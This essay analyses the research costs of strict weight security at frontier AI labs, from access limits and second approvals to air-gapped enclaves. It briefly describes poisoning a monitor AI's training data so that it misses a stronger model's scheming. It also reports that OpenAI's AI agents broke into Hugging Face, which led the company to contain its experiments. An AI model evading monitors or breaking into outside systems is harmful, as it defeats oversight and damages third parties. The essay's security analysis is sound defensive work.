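Suppose the lead is six months and the slowdown lasts a year. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, expected American companies to have roughly this lead over China in 2026. A 20% slowdown sets research back 2.4 months, so *d* must be above 0.4. For instance, security would have to cut the chance of theft from 70% to less than 30%. A 5% slowdown sets research back only 0.6 months, so *d* must be above 0.1.

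| Slowdown over 12 months | Lead lost | *d* needed, 3-month lead | *d* needed, 6-month lead | *d* needed, 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 months | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 2.4 months | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 6 months | impossible | impossible | 0.5 |

Whether the slowdown is worth accepting depends heavily on the lab's lead over the likely thief. A lab that is a year ahead can justify a 20% slowdown if security removes a fifth of the risk, but a lab that is three months ahead would need almost perfect protection to justify the same slowdown.

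Nobody knows *d* with much confidence. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought that even after an all-out private effort, China would probably be able to steal the weights if that were its top priority, and that only something like a government project could bring the probability of theft down to single digits. If theft is otherwise certain and "probably" means more than half, the private effort gives a *d* below 0.5, which would justify a slowdown of less than 25% in the six-month example. The government project gives a *d* above 0.9, which would justify a slowdown of up to about 45%.

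Other experts would give very different figures. According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, some of the people RAND consulted in 2024 thought SL3 was enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. If either group is right, moving from SL3 to SL5 does little to protect the lead from those states, and even a small slowdown is hard to justify on this calculation. The case for accepting the slowdown depends on the view in between, that SL5 would stop many attacks that SL3 would not.

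The claim that the risk is high to begin with has better support. Dean polled security professionals at workshops on AI security and found a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried than most, and the poll doesn't measure how much of the risk security would remove.

The calculation is also a little too strict in some cases. If a theft succeeds early, the lab loses its lead and then keeps working more slowly than a rival that has caught up, so the slowdown does its full harm. The slowdown does no extra harm if the theft comes at the end of the year, because the lab would have lost its lead anyway. A lab that expects a late theft can therefore accept a somewhat larger slowdown than the table shows.

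### Paying early or late

A 10% slowdown for two years shortens a lab's lead by 2.4 months, the same as a 40% slowdown for six months. Aschenbrenner prefers the longer, milder slowdown. He expects the US government to demand a security crackdown eventually, perhaps on the verge of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and he thinks extreme measures introduced without preparation would slow research much more than measures that a lab had improved step by step.

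In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote both of RAND's reports on AI theft, favors postponing the slowdown. The SL5 Task Force does too. Nevo argues that having the tools for SL5 ready doesn't by itself slow AI progress. Nevo's plan and Aschenbrenner's both require an early start on buildings and hardware. Brundage adds that building these takes longer than the time between model generations, whereas later AI systems may be able to do much of the safety research.

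When a lab should activate SL5 depends partly on when theft would do the most damage. If the models it trains before activation matter much less than later ones, the lab gives up little by waiting.

### What the calculation leaves out

The value of a month of lead depends on how long the lead is. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one or two years would leave reasonable time to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of one or two months would mean a breakneck race with no time for safety. On that view, a lab with a short lead should worry about every month it would lose to security as well as every month it would lose to theft.

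Stolen weights can also speed up the thief's research. The ailabwatch post *AI companies aren't planning to secure* considers AI systems that are as useful to a company as making its employees work ten times faster. The post's guess is that such systems would roughly triple the overall pace of progress, since computing power matters more than labour. A rival that stole one would catch up and also start moving faster, so the lab could lose more than its current lead. The post argues that a developer in this position couldn't give safety much priority without losing the race.

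Other harms don't involve the lead. A terrorist group or hostile government could run a stolen model without its safeguards, and the victims might have no connection with the lab. This risk depends heavily on who steals the model. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* points out that the most capable states don't want terrorists to have such a model either, and expresses hope that any state that stole one would guard it. Keeping out criminals and weaker states is therefore valuable even if China can still get in. This is a good argument for SL3 and SL4, where the slowdown is smaller, and a weaker one for SL5.

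Sabotage is another omission, and limits on outgoing data do little to prevent it. Researchers have to bring large amounts of data into a protected network to train models, and an attacker could tamper with that data. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes an attacker who corrupts the training data of a smaller AI that monitors a more powerful one for signs of scheming, so that the smaller AI misses them. According to the post, this would probably be much easier than stealing weights from a well-defended lab. Some SL5 measures would help, such as running only tested and signed code, but a lab that measured its security only by how well it prevented theft would overlook the risk of sabotage.

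Outsiders bear much of the harm, so a lab and a government can reach different decisions from the same figures. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an AI system for use in wartime, which wouldn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime.

Some of the effects a lab may overlook when choosing its level of security are reasons against accepting the slowdown. Slower research delays whatever good the models would do, such as new medicines, and that delay affects people outside the lab too. Strict security would also slow safety research, possibly more than other research. Counting all the effects would probably favour more security than a lab would choose for itself, but how much more depends on how likely one thinks the worst misuse is.

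### Slower progress as a benefit

People who think frontier AI is advancing too fast to be safe might count the lost speed as a benefit, and might accept strict security even if it reduced theft only slightly. But someone can want slower progress without accepting this argument, since there are more direct ways to slow down than making researchers wait for approvals.

In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, the blogger Harjas (2026) argues that America shouldn't let its labs build more advanced AI until they are secure against state hackers. As evidence that the labs are far from secure, the post describes how the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. Taking over accounts is a long way from copying the weights, though larger attacks often begin that way. Harjas wants the American labs to keep their lead so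 that they can develop AI slowly and safely, and argues that they would lose it if China stole an AI that could do research better than people.

In this argument, security lets a lab slow down later, when its models are most dangerous. That isn't a reason to welcome the delays that security itself causes, which can use up the lead the lab needs to slow down. A lab with a six-month lead that loses 2.4 months to security has 3.6 months left to spend on safety. It would do better to lose as little time as possible to security and then slow down deliberately, with its researchers working on safety instead of waiting for approvals.

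Unilateral security is also a limited way to slow the frontier. If a lab with a six-month lead slows by 20% and its rival doesn't, the rival catches up after 30 months, and the frontier then moves at the rival's speed. Slowing the frontier for 30 months might still be valuable, particularly if the dangerous period is short.

Strict security could even speed up AI development. *Peter Jordan's Quick takes* describes a world where anyone can easily steal any trained model. Nobody would gain a profit or a military advantage from paying for training, so hardly anyone would invest in it, except perhaps as philanthropy. Strong security protects those gains, which gives companies and countries more reason to race for them. The argument holds in that extreme case, but labs already spend enormous sums on training with security that outsiders put at only SL2 or SL3. The risk of theft doesn't seem to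 deter them much, so removing it probably wouldn't speed them up much.

A related objection is that a country that can't see its rival's models may assume the worst and race harder, whereas if each side could steal the other's models, both would know how capable those models were. But a country that steals a model to inspect it can also use it, and a model that can do AI research would help that country build the next one. Inspections, or access through a restricted interface, could provide some of the same reassurance without handing over the weights, if each side could be sure it was seeing the other's best model.

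### Rivals who don't slow down

Accepting a slowdown is easier to defend if everyone slows down, but foreign competitors may not. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in October 2026 that, according to researchers, China's embrace of open-weight models was closing its capability gap with the United States. A shrinking gap reduces *L*, which raises the standard that security has to meet.

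America's advantage in computing power weakens the case for accepting slower research, but it also makes the slowdown less damaging. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* describes computing power as the most important ingredient in frontier AI and says democracies have a substantial lead in it. A thief can't copy data centres along with the weights, so a lab with more computers might rebuild part of its lead after a theft. The same advantage would help a lab stay ahead while strict security slowed its research.

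*Implications of the AI Security Gap* says it is quite possible that rivals would be less than a year behind the first lab to build AI as capable as people, even if nobody stole that lab's model. In that case, security would delay rivals by less than a year. The post expects several groups to get such systems unless the US government takes strong action.

### Insights that leak anyway

A rival can also catch up without stealing the weights. Dean estimates that an attacker would need to take only about 1 kilobyte of text to get a month's most valuable algorithmic secrets, compared with 2 terabytes for a model's weights. In 2025, about 1,000 employees at a leading American lab could probably have reproduced such secrets from memory.

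These secrets are valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 which found that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that kept receiving a lab's new methods could keep up with much of its progress, although it would still have to train its own models. If such leaks would erase half of a six-month lead anyway, protecting the weights can save only the other three months. The *d* needed to justify a 20% slowdown then rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

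It is less clear how much research leaks through spying. In 2022, Ladish and Heim's *Information security considerations for AI and the long term* made an early case for better security at AI labs. A commenter replied that very little of the research that advances AI reaches other researchers through espionage. Much of that research was still public then. Leading labs have since stopped publishing most of their advances, so theft may matter more now, but researchers still change jobs and take what they know with them.

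Rivals can also learn from a model's answers through distillation, which means training a new model on the output of a better one. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported on a flaw that the security firm Xint found in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations. The flaw let researchers move one model's reasoning traces, the working it produces before an answer, into another model. Such traces could make distillation cheaper. No limit on access to the weights would have prevented this, because the traces came out through the ordinary service.

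Brundage still considers weights worth protecting, because stolen ideas need computers to be useful and distilled copies will sometimes fall short of the original. This argument is strongest for a model that is expensive to train and hard to imitate. If rivals could match a model within a few months using leaked ideas and copied answers, stealing the weights would save them little time, and a lab would have less reason to slow its research to prevent the theft.

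## How access limits, fewer copies and second approvals delay work

Whether strict security is justified depends on how much it slows research, and the percentages used in that argument so far have been illustrative. A better estimate has to start with which daily tasks the rules delay, how long people wait each time, and whether they can do other work in the meantime.

### Which tasks need the weights

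Any computer that runs a model needs the weights, but the person using it often doesn't. The draft SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, lists four kinds of work for which systems need direct access to the weights: training, inference (running a finished model), fine-tuning, and mechanistic interpretability (studying how a network arrives at its output). A researcher who sends the model a question relies on inference but needs only its reply.

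| Task | What the person usually needs | When they have to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Progress figures and control of the settings | When they change the training code, or want to study a saved version elsewhere |
| Fine-tuning | A way to send data in and get test results out | When a new method needs a function that the interface lacks |
| Inference | Text | Rarely |
| Evaluation | Text, and sometimes the probabilities of other answers | When a test needs a special version of the model |
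| Interpretability | The model's internal activity, and sometimes the weights | When they write new analysis code or need a lot of output |
| Debugging | Error messages, summary figures, and occasionally individual values | When the fault is in code that touches the weights |

Training staff rarely look at individual weights, but their code can access them, so RAND recommends that two people approve every update to that code at SL3. A team that changes its training code daily would need these approvals every day.

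Evaluators can do most of their work with just the model's text output. They learn more if they can also see how likely the model was to give other answers, but *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) names GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 as the last closed models known to let outsiders look up the probability of any answer they chose. A lab can give its own staff more access than it gives customers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes tiers of access that run from text, through probabilities and fine-tuning, up to the weights. If a lab builds good interfaces for the middle tiers, its evaluators will seldom have to ask for the weights.

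Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to run under strict weight security. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) argues that testers need to fine-tune a model to see the full range of what it can do, and that they also benefit from versions without safety measures. A lab can provide such a version through an API (a channel for sending requests to a model) without handing over the weights. But RAND's SL3 measures include blocking queries about dangerous content, and rule out any separate API that gets around the blocks. Taken literally, these measures would stop even a lab's own staff from testing whether a model can explain how to make a weapon. The lab would need someone to approve an exception.

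Access limits could slow interpretability researchers the most, because they study the inside of the model. *Structured access* (2022) suggested that an outside researcher could send the developer a tool that automates the analysis, and the developer could run it and send back the results. The same arrangement would work for a lab's own staff, but if a person handles every request, researchers have to wait each time they want to follow up a surprising result.

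Software can remove most of that wait. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a researcher writes ordinary code saying what to read or change inside a model. The software converts the code into a list of operations and sends it to the server that holds the model, so the researcher needs no local copy of the weights. The server runs these operations together with the model's own and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. In one example, a researcher gives a model the text "The truth is the" and switches on three neurons, which changes the next word from "truth" to "lie".

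The system was designed for models whose weights are already public, though, and it lets users save almost any value. A lab would have to limit output to stop someone from saving the weights piece by piece. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could adopt the system while keeping their weights secret.

The same paper suggests that limited access to weights isn't the only thing that holds interpretability back. It surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open models, which anyone can download. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied only weak models, which scored below 40 percent on a standard test of general knowledge, although much better open models were available. The paper attributes this partly to the difficulty of running large models. Researchers at a frontier lab have more computers and more help, so they probably use large models more often, but some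 of their work will be on small models that the rules don't cover.

Short delays add up when debugging takes many quick attempts. An engineer looking for a fault might stop the program, inspect some values, change a line and start again, 20 times in an afternoon. If each attempt takes five minutes, the job takes an hour and 40 minutes. A 15-minute check before each attempt would stretch it to six hours and 40 minutes. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding wherever code can reach the weights, so this kind of session would have to change completely.

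Engineers can avoid some of these delays. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that a standard tool can check the sizes and types of the data in an experiment without the real weights, which catches many mistakes before the code goes to the server. Engineers can also reproduce many faults on a small model. Others appear only at full scale, and delays in fixing them are expensive because a large training cluster may stand idle in the meantime.

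### How many people would lose access

RAND's SL3 limits include a cap of 100 people who may run their own code on the weights. How much these limits would slow research depends on how many people work with the weights now, and labs don't appear to publish that number.

The figure of 1,000 people with access to model weights, which is sometimes cited, comes from Dean's 2025 forecast. Dean assumed, rather than counted, that around 1,000 staff at leading American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could interact with the weights in their daily research. Dean expected these companies to keep broad access through 2025 because they gained more from it than they would from tighter security. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines, including laptops. This is consistent with broad access, but Thiergart didn't say how many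 people had it.

Dean also predicts that only 100 to 300 people will have privileged access at a leading company in 2027. The prediction is about algorithmic secrets and assumes AI will be doing much of the research by then, so it is weak evidence of how many people a lab needs to work on its weights today.

If the assumption of 1,000 is right, RAND's limit would stop nine in ten of these people from running their own code on the weights. RAND would let any number of trusted users with a concrete need fine-tune through an approved interface, but anyone who needed something more unusual would have to ask a colleague.

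If each of the 900 people without access needed one custom run a month, and each run took two hours of a colleague's time, the 100 people with access would each spend 18 hours a month on other people's experiments, or about a tenth of their working time. They would need to read the code before running it, because otherwise the limit on access would protect very little.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND itself believes better interfaces greatly reduce the conflict between security and research. But these interfaces help least with new methods, and a lab least wants to slow down the people who invent them.

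### What fewer copies change

Researchers at SL3 can't make extra copies of the weights, so they can run only as many experiments in parallel as the protected research cluster has room for. If they have ten experiments and the cluster has room for four, the other six wait, even if there are idle chips in the next building.

Computing power often limits the number of copies before security does. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite a model with 530 billion parameters that takes up a terabyte of memory on the chips that run it, so giving every researcher a private copy would be wasteful even if theft weren't a concern. Researchers can safely share a copy only if one person's experiment can't interfere with another's. According to the same paper, an internal Anthropic tool called Garçon let researchers run any code on a model, so each user needed a separate copy. NDIF, the shared service that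 runs NNsight experiments, restricts what users can do to the model, so it can serve many of them from one copy.

Sharing a copy can even save time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed a common interpretability experiment on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. A researcher working alone had to load the model first, which took longer for larger models. The shared server had already loaded it, and sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay. The shared server was faster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. Frontier models are far larger than any of these, so the saving might be greater, although a busy server would also have a queue.

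Sharing one copy of a model is harder for teams that fine-tune it, because each full fine-tuning run produces a new set of weights as large as the original and as attractive to a thief. Researchers can avoid this by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works only on top of the original model. Ten teams can then share one copy, each with its own adapter. A team that wants to change the whole model still needs storage inside the protected system for every version it makes.

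Saved checkpoints raise the same problem on a larger scale. A training run regularly saves the whole model so that it can resume after a crash. A 90-day run that saves a 2-terabyte model twice a day leaves 180 versions, or 360 terabytes. RAND's rule doesn't stop the training cluster from saving them, but researchers elsewhere can't simply copy one to study. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* notes that questions about how training data affects a model often require checkpoints, gradients (the error signals used in training) or the data itself. A lab must also guard every checkpoint it keeps, which gives it a reason to delete old ones. A researcher who later needs a deleted one would have to repeat the training that produced it.

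Approval can take longer than the work itself, most clearly when a lab moves weights between clusters. Copying 2 terabytes over a connection of 100 gigabits a second takes less than three minutes. Getting the approvals that SL3 requires for a new copy is likely to take longer, even if everyone answers quickly. RAND allows a single approval to cover a fixed number of copies, so a lab that plans a move weeks ahead may lose no time. The delay mainly affects unplanned moves, such as when a cluster fails or chips become free for a weekend.

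At SL5, such moves become much harder. Each weight enclave has to be in a single facility, and because of the limit on outgoing data, full weights can reach another facility only if someone carries them there on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues say this may make training one model across several sites infeasible.

### Who gives the second approval

Multi-party approval requires at least two authorized people to agree to a sensitive action, so that one dishonest employee or stolen account isn't enough to carry it out. RAND says nobody should be able to bypass the rule, even with the "force submit" option that many programming tools offer for emergencies. If a training run breaks at three in the morning and the repair touches sensitive code, the engineer on duty has to wake someone up to approve it.

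The SL5 draft calls its second-approval rule dual authorization. Labs decide which actions need it, with emphasis on those involving the protected models or their encryption keys. Thiergart and colleagues add that one of the two people approving any operation on the weights must be a custodian, someone who has passed the strictest of five levels of vetting. A lab can enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone.

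Custodians could easily become a bottleneck. Under the draft, only they may go unescorted into the rooms that give access to the protected network, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including staff at the second-highest level of vetting, needs a custodian beside them continuously. A lab would have to put most of its researchers through the strictest vetting or employ many escorts. Even keeping one custodian on duty around the clock takes at least five people, since a week has 168 hours and a normal job covers about 40.

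Labs already use milder forms of these rules. Anthropic had two-party authorization for access to model weights by May 2025. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, OpenAI built a tool called AccessManager that gives staff temporary access. The article also says that several people must approve any grant of access to unreleased weights. Neither company appears to have published how long its staff wait for access.

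The length of each grant matters as much as the wait. A four-hour wait equals 5% of the working time in a two-week grant (80 hours) but half of the working time in a one-day grant. Researchers who know what they will need can avoid the wait by renewing a grant before it runs out. Approvals for individual actions are harder to request early, because the researcher often doesn't know the next action until the last one has finished.

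### What a wait does to output

If a researcher's iterations each take seven hours, adding a two-hour wait for approval lengthens them to nine. A researcher who does nothing else during the wait then completes 2/9, or 22%, fewer iterations in the same time. One who can spend half of the wait on another experiment loses only one hour per iteration and completes 12.5% fewer. If only one iteration in five needs approval, the average wait is 24 minutes per iteration, and the researcher completes about 5% fewer even without doing other work while waiting.

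AI agents lose much more from the same wait, because they work faster. If an agent takes ten minutes over each step and then waits 30 minutes for a person to approve the step, each step takes 40 minutes and the agent's output falls by 75%.

| Wait for each approval | Fall in seven-hour iterations | Fall in an agent's ten-minute steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1% | 33% |
| 30 minutes | 7% | 75% |
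| 2 hours | 22% | 92% |
| 8 hours | 53% | 98% |

These figures assume that no other work happens during each wait for approval. A lab could make up the lost steps by running four agents instead of one, if the agents work on separate problems and the 30 minutes is mostly time spent in a queue. But if the approver spends 30 minutes checking each step, one approver can approve only two steps an hour, however many agents the lab runs.

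The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would avoid this problem for most experiments by letting AI models write and run them in confined environments outside the weight enclaves, without full human review of the code. An agent would have to wait for a person only when its work needed new code next to the weights. As agents do more of the research, which work needs approval will matter more than how quickly people give it.

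### How long people wait in practice

The best evidence on waiting for approval comes from code review, in which a programmer's colleagues check a change before it becomes part of the shared code. The comparison is imperfect because a code reviewer reads for quality as well as safety, while someone who approves access may only need to confirm that the request makes sense. But both have to interrupt their own work to review the request.

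Code reviews at Google, Microsoft and open-source projects typically take about 24 hours, according to earlier research cited in *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022). The paper also cites a Microsoft study in which slow responses were the top complaint. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) collected organizations' expectations rather than actual waiting times. Google expects feedback within 24 working hours, reviews at Meta start to feel slow after about a day, and Palantir expects them to be done in hours. Contributors to Linux may wait more than a week at busy times.

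Code review is probably slower for research software. In a survey of engineers who write software for scientists, *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) found that the vast majority got a first response within a week, but many waited four to seven days. The delays also depend on things a lab can control. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) found that reviews finish sooner when the queue is short, the change is small, and the author and reviewer are experienced.

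If a researcher's iterations take seven hours each, adding a wait of one eight-hour working day to each would more than halve the number completed, assuming the researcher does nothing else while waiting. Software companies don't lose half their output to code review, presumably because programmers start on the next change while they wait. AI researchers can often do the same.

AI-written code has made review queues longer. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and that AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. The changes people submitted also doubled in length. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

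Waits like these grow faster than the workload. An approver who needs an average of six minutes per request can handle ten an hour. If requests arrive at random, the standard queueing formula puts the average time from request to answer at 1/(10 − *r*) hours, where *r* is the number of requests per hour. At six requests an hour, that average is 15 minutes. A 50% increase, to nine requests an hour, raises it to an hour. A lab that adds AI agents without adding approvers could turn a tolerable delay into a serious one within months.

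Meta responded by letting software approve the safest changes. Its system scores each change for risk, has an AI model read it, and sends anything doubtful to a person. Adams and colleagues report that the system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes, with a median time in review 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. (They also report that the time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%.) The comparison wasn't randomized, and the software gets the easy cases, so the 35% difference doesn't show how much time the system would save on difficult changes.

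AI reviewers start quickly. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that an AI reviewer took a median of 1.2 minutes to begin reviewing a proposed code change when it and the AI author came from different products, and 4.7 minutes when they came from the same one. But RAND's rule requires two people. An AI reviewer could do most of the checking and leave the second person only a minute or two of work, but the change would still wait until that person was free.

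In August 2026, OpenAI gave one of the clearest public accounts of such delays at a frontier lab, after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that raising the security of its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company stopped many of the experiments in which frontier models could run code or use the internet, then reviewed them one by one to decide which could safely resume. A significant number were still on hold when it published the statement. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

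OpenAI was mainly trying to contain its own models rather than protect its weights from thieves, and part of the delay came from new monitoring and isolation. Still, the case-by-case clearance resembles the security review that RAND proposes at SL3. The account also suggests that the wait is worst when a lab introduces new rules while hundreds of experiments are already running. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Other labs could do the same if they worry that security will slow safety research more than other research.

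### What a second person prevents

Second approvals take time but can also save it, since a bad change to a training system may waste days of work. A second reader might also catch simple mistakes, such as a password left in the code, although automatic scanners can find many of these too. RAND reports that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes on the code-sharing site GitHub contain an unprotected password, key or similar secret, and that Toyota and Microsoft both suffered breaches after exposing credentials there.

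Changes that Meta's software reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. This was mostly to be expected, because the software handled the safest changes. But experts who examined the incidents that did occur concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. For routine changes, a second person may therefore add delay but very little protection against accidents.

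Most of the value of second approvals seems to come from a small number of risky changes. In an example from Adams and colleagues, Meta's risk score flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. A lab that required a second approval only for the riskiest tenth would avoid most of the waiting and keep more than half of the benefit. This works for honest mistakes, but a spy would try to make a harmful change look safe, so a lab worried about spies has to require approval for every change that could expose the weights.

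The rule is mainly meant to guard against spies and stolen accounts, and how well it works depends on how many people have access. Dean assumes that up to 1% of staff at a leading American lab secretly work for a foreign state or are under its control, basing half of that rate loosely on the Manhattan Project. If each person independently has a 1% chance of being an insider of this kind, the odds are as follows.

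| People with access | Chance of at least one insider | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |

With 1,000 people, a second approval offers little protection against a state that can put two of its insiders in touch, because it will almost certainly have at least two. With 20 people, a second approval cuts the risk from 18% to about 2%. The real figures would be less favourable, because a state that recruits one employee may then recruit that person's friends, and an honest colleague may approve a harmful request that looks reasonable. But limiting access and requiring a second approval clearly work better together. Combining them also makes delays worse, because when only 20 people can approve a request, all of them will often be busy.

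## What isolated networks and protected hardware cost

In addition to requiring approvals and limiting access, a lab at SL5 cuts its research network off from the internet and runs its most valuable models on chips that encrypt the data leaving them. Isolation mainly takes up researchers' time, while encryption mainly takes up computing power, which a lab can replace by buying more chips if it can get them. Engineers have measured the overhead of encryption fairly well on small systems, but estimates of the time lost to isolation come mostly from reasoning about how the rules would affect a researcher's week.

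### One experiment inside the air gap

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes weight enclaves inside a larger air-gapped network where the lab develops, trains and uses its models. The network can cover several sites, including a city office far from the data centre, as long as encrypted links join them and every site follows the SL5 rules. The enclaves contain only the protected models and the few programs that need direct access to them. Models that the lab considers less dangerous can run outside the enclaves.

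The researcher described earlier suspects that a fault in fine-tuning makes the newest model stop too early on long proofs. The first step is to ask the model for a few hundred proofs, which the researcher can do from a desk on the outer network because the enclave accepts requests and sends back text.

The researcher then writes a new fine-tuning method and tries it on a small model. Such code can run on the outer network without a full human review, so an AI agent could write 20 variants of the method and test them overnight in confined environments. The draft treats these AI-run experiments as a main use of the outer network.

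The wait comes when the method has to run on the frontier model. If the enclave's approved fine-tuning program can do the job with different settings, the run can start. If the method needs new code, the lab has to test whether that code is secure enough to resist a state attacker and sign it cryptographically before the enclave will run it. Researchers can't debug interactively inside the enclave, so each fix has to be tested and signed again.

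The draft doesn't estimate how long approval takes. Suppose it takes two days, and a researcher's method works on the fourth version of the code. If the faults appear only on the frontier model, every version needs approval and the researcher waits eight days in total. If the researcher can find them all on a small model outside the isolated network, only the last version needs approval and the wait is two days. The delay therefore depends on how well small models predict the behaviour of large ones, which varies a lot between research topics.

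The signing rule also applies to everything that runs on the enclave's AI chips, down to the routines that carry out single operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Signing every routine isn't enough, because an attacker could combine several harmless ones to leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chip could check that routines run in an approved order, or that the lab could merge many routines into one larger program and verify that it leaks nothing.

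Both methods suit a training run that repeats the same operations for months. Exploratory work is harder because reading a value halfway through the model changes the order of operations. The draft lists the feasibility of these methods for training, fine-tuning and interpretability as an open question.

### Bringing in data and software

Suppose the researcher now wants to test the new method on proofs that a university put online last week. Downloading them would normally take a minute. Under the draft, all outside data goes first to a staging area, physically separate from the lab's internal systems. Software there checks text, code, configuration files, images, audio and video for content designed to attack AI models, such as training examples that plant a backdoor. People then review what the software flags, or a sample of it.

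The number of false alarms determines how much work this creates. Suppose the software wrongly flags one document in a thousand, and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. A test set of 5,000 proofs would produce five false alarms, which take ten minutes to review. A training set of a billion documents would produce a million, which would take one person about 17 years of full-time work. For the training set, the lab would do better to check a sample of the flagged documents and discard the rest, losing about a thousandth of its data.

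Large datasets may therefore cause less trouble than small, urgent imports. AI researchers rely on many open-source packages and often discover mid-task that they need another one. A lab can keep screened copies of popular packages inside the network, so most requests involve no wait. A package requested for the first time would have to go through staging, as would each new version.

Screening may also offer little protection in return for these delays. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available defences are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem. They want labs to record which detector version screened which data, so that labs can rescan the data when detectors improve. A lab could lower the threshold for flagging, but this would cause more false alarms and could still miss a well-made attack.

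Some work can't be done behind an air gap. A lab can't train an agent on live websites, so the agent has to practise on saved copies or simulations. Researchers also can't query a competitor's model to compare its answers with their own model's. They can still use the lab's own AI models as assistants, because the outer network is meant for using models as well as building them. Those assistants could answer some of the questions researchers would otherwise look up online, and could rewrite a missing software package from scratch.

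### Working in secured rooms

The draft requires every computer that can access the protected information to be in a "Red Zone" built to US government standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. People enter and leave through pairs of interlocking doors. The rooms are soundproofed and shielded against radio signals, and they have no windows unless safety rules require them. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing are forbidden, so phones stay outside.

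An isolated network ends remote work on anything protected. Researchers can't check on a training run from home. Two colleagues in different cities can't discuss a result by video call from their desks while both have it on screen. They can write to each other over the outer network, or one of them can travel.

The missing tools, slower imports and lost conversations probably slow research more than walking in and out of the room does, but their effect is much harder to estimate. If going in and out takes ten minutes and a researcher does it four times a day, that takes 40 minutes, or about 8% of an eight-hour day.

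Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, researchers at Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, proposed similar rooms for outside auditors who need access to a model's weights. They named upkeep and inconvenience as the two main drawbacks. In a footnote, they ask whether the inconvenience would cut productivity by 20%, by a factor of two or by a factor of ten, and leave the question for later work. A lab with a comfortable lead might tolerate a 20% loss, but a tenfold loss would be close to stopping work.

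Their proposal also concerned auditors, who might spend a few weeks in such a room, whereas a lab's researchers would be there for years. The researchers would learn the routines and build tools that suit the room, which should reduce the loss over time, but they could also get tired of working there and leave.

Volkov and colleagues suggest a milder alternative, a locked-down laptop that can only connect to the company's research system. It has no ports for storage devices or printers, so information leaves only as fast as a person can read the screen. The lab can lock the laptop remotely if its user behaves strangely. Such laptops would preserve remote work and could be a sensible choice for a lab below SL5. The SL5 draft rules them out for protected work because even a locked-down laptop is outside the Red Zone when used at home.

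### One enclave, one building

No network may connect two weight enclaves directly, so a lab training one model across distant sites would have to send updates between the sites on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues therefore doubt that such training is feasible.

The problem is delay more than capacity. Suppose a courier takes two hours to drive 2 terabytes of updates from one site to another. That is an average of 2.2 gigabits a second, and a van could carry a hundred times as much. But in ordinary training, the chips exchange updates after every step. If a step takes 30 seconds, each site would finish 240 steps during the drive without the other's updates.

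In a suggestion it calls speculative, the draft proposes swapping updates by disk once a day during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Daily swaps might suit reinforcement learning better than other kinds of training, because each site can generate many practice attempts before it needs an update. Researchers would still have to redesign their methods around a daily delivery, and a fault that spread in one delivery could not be corrected until the next.

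How much a lab loses depends on how its computing power is spread across sites. If its largest training run fits in one data centre, the rule has little effect. If its computing power is split equally among three distant sites, a single run can use only a third of it. The other two sites can still run smaller experiments, so the rule would reduce the size of the lab's largest run more than the number of its experiments.

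This rule could still change. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether long-distance connections between enclaves can be secured against states, even with several encryption devices in a row, and they ask for evidence. If the connections can be secured, labs might be able to avoid the disks. A lab choosing sites now can't count on that, so it has a reason to put more of its chips in one place.

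### How protected chips slow work down

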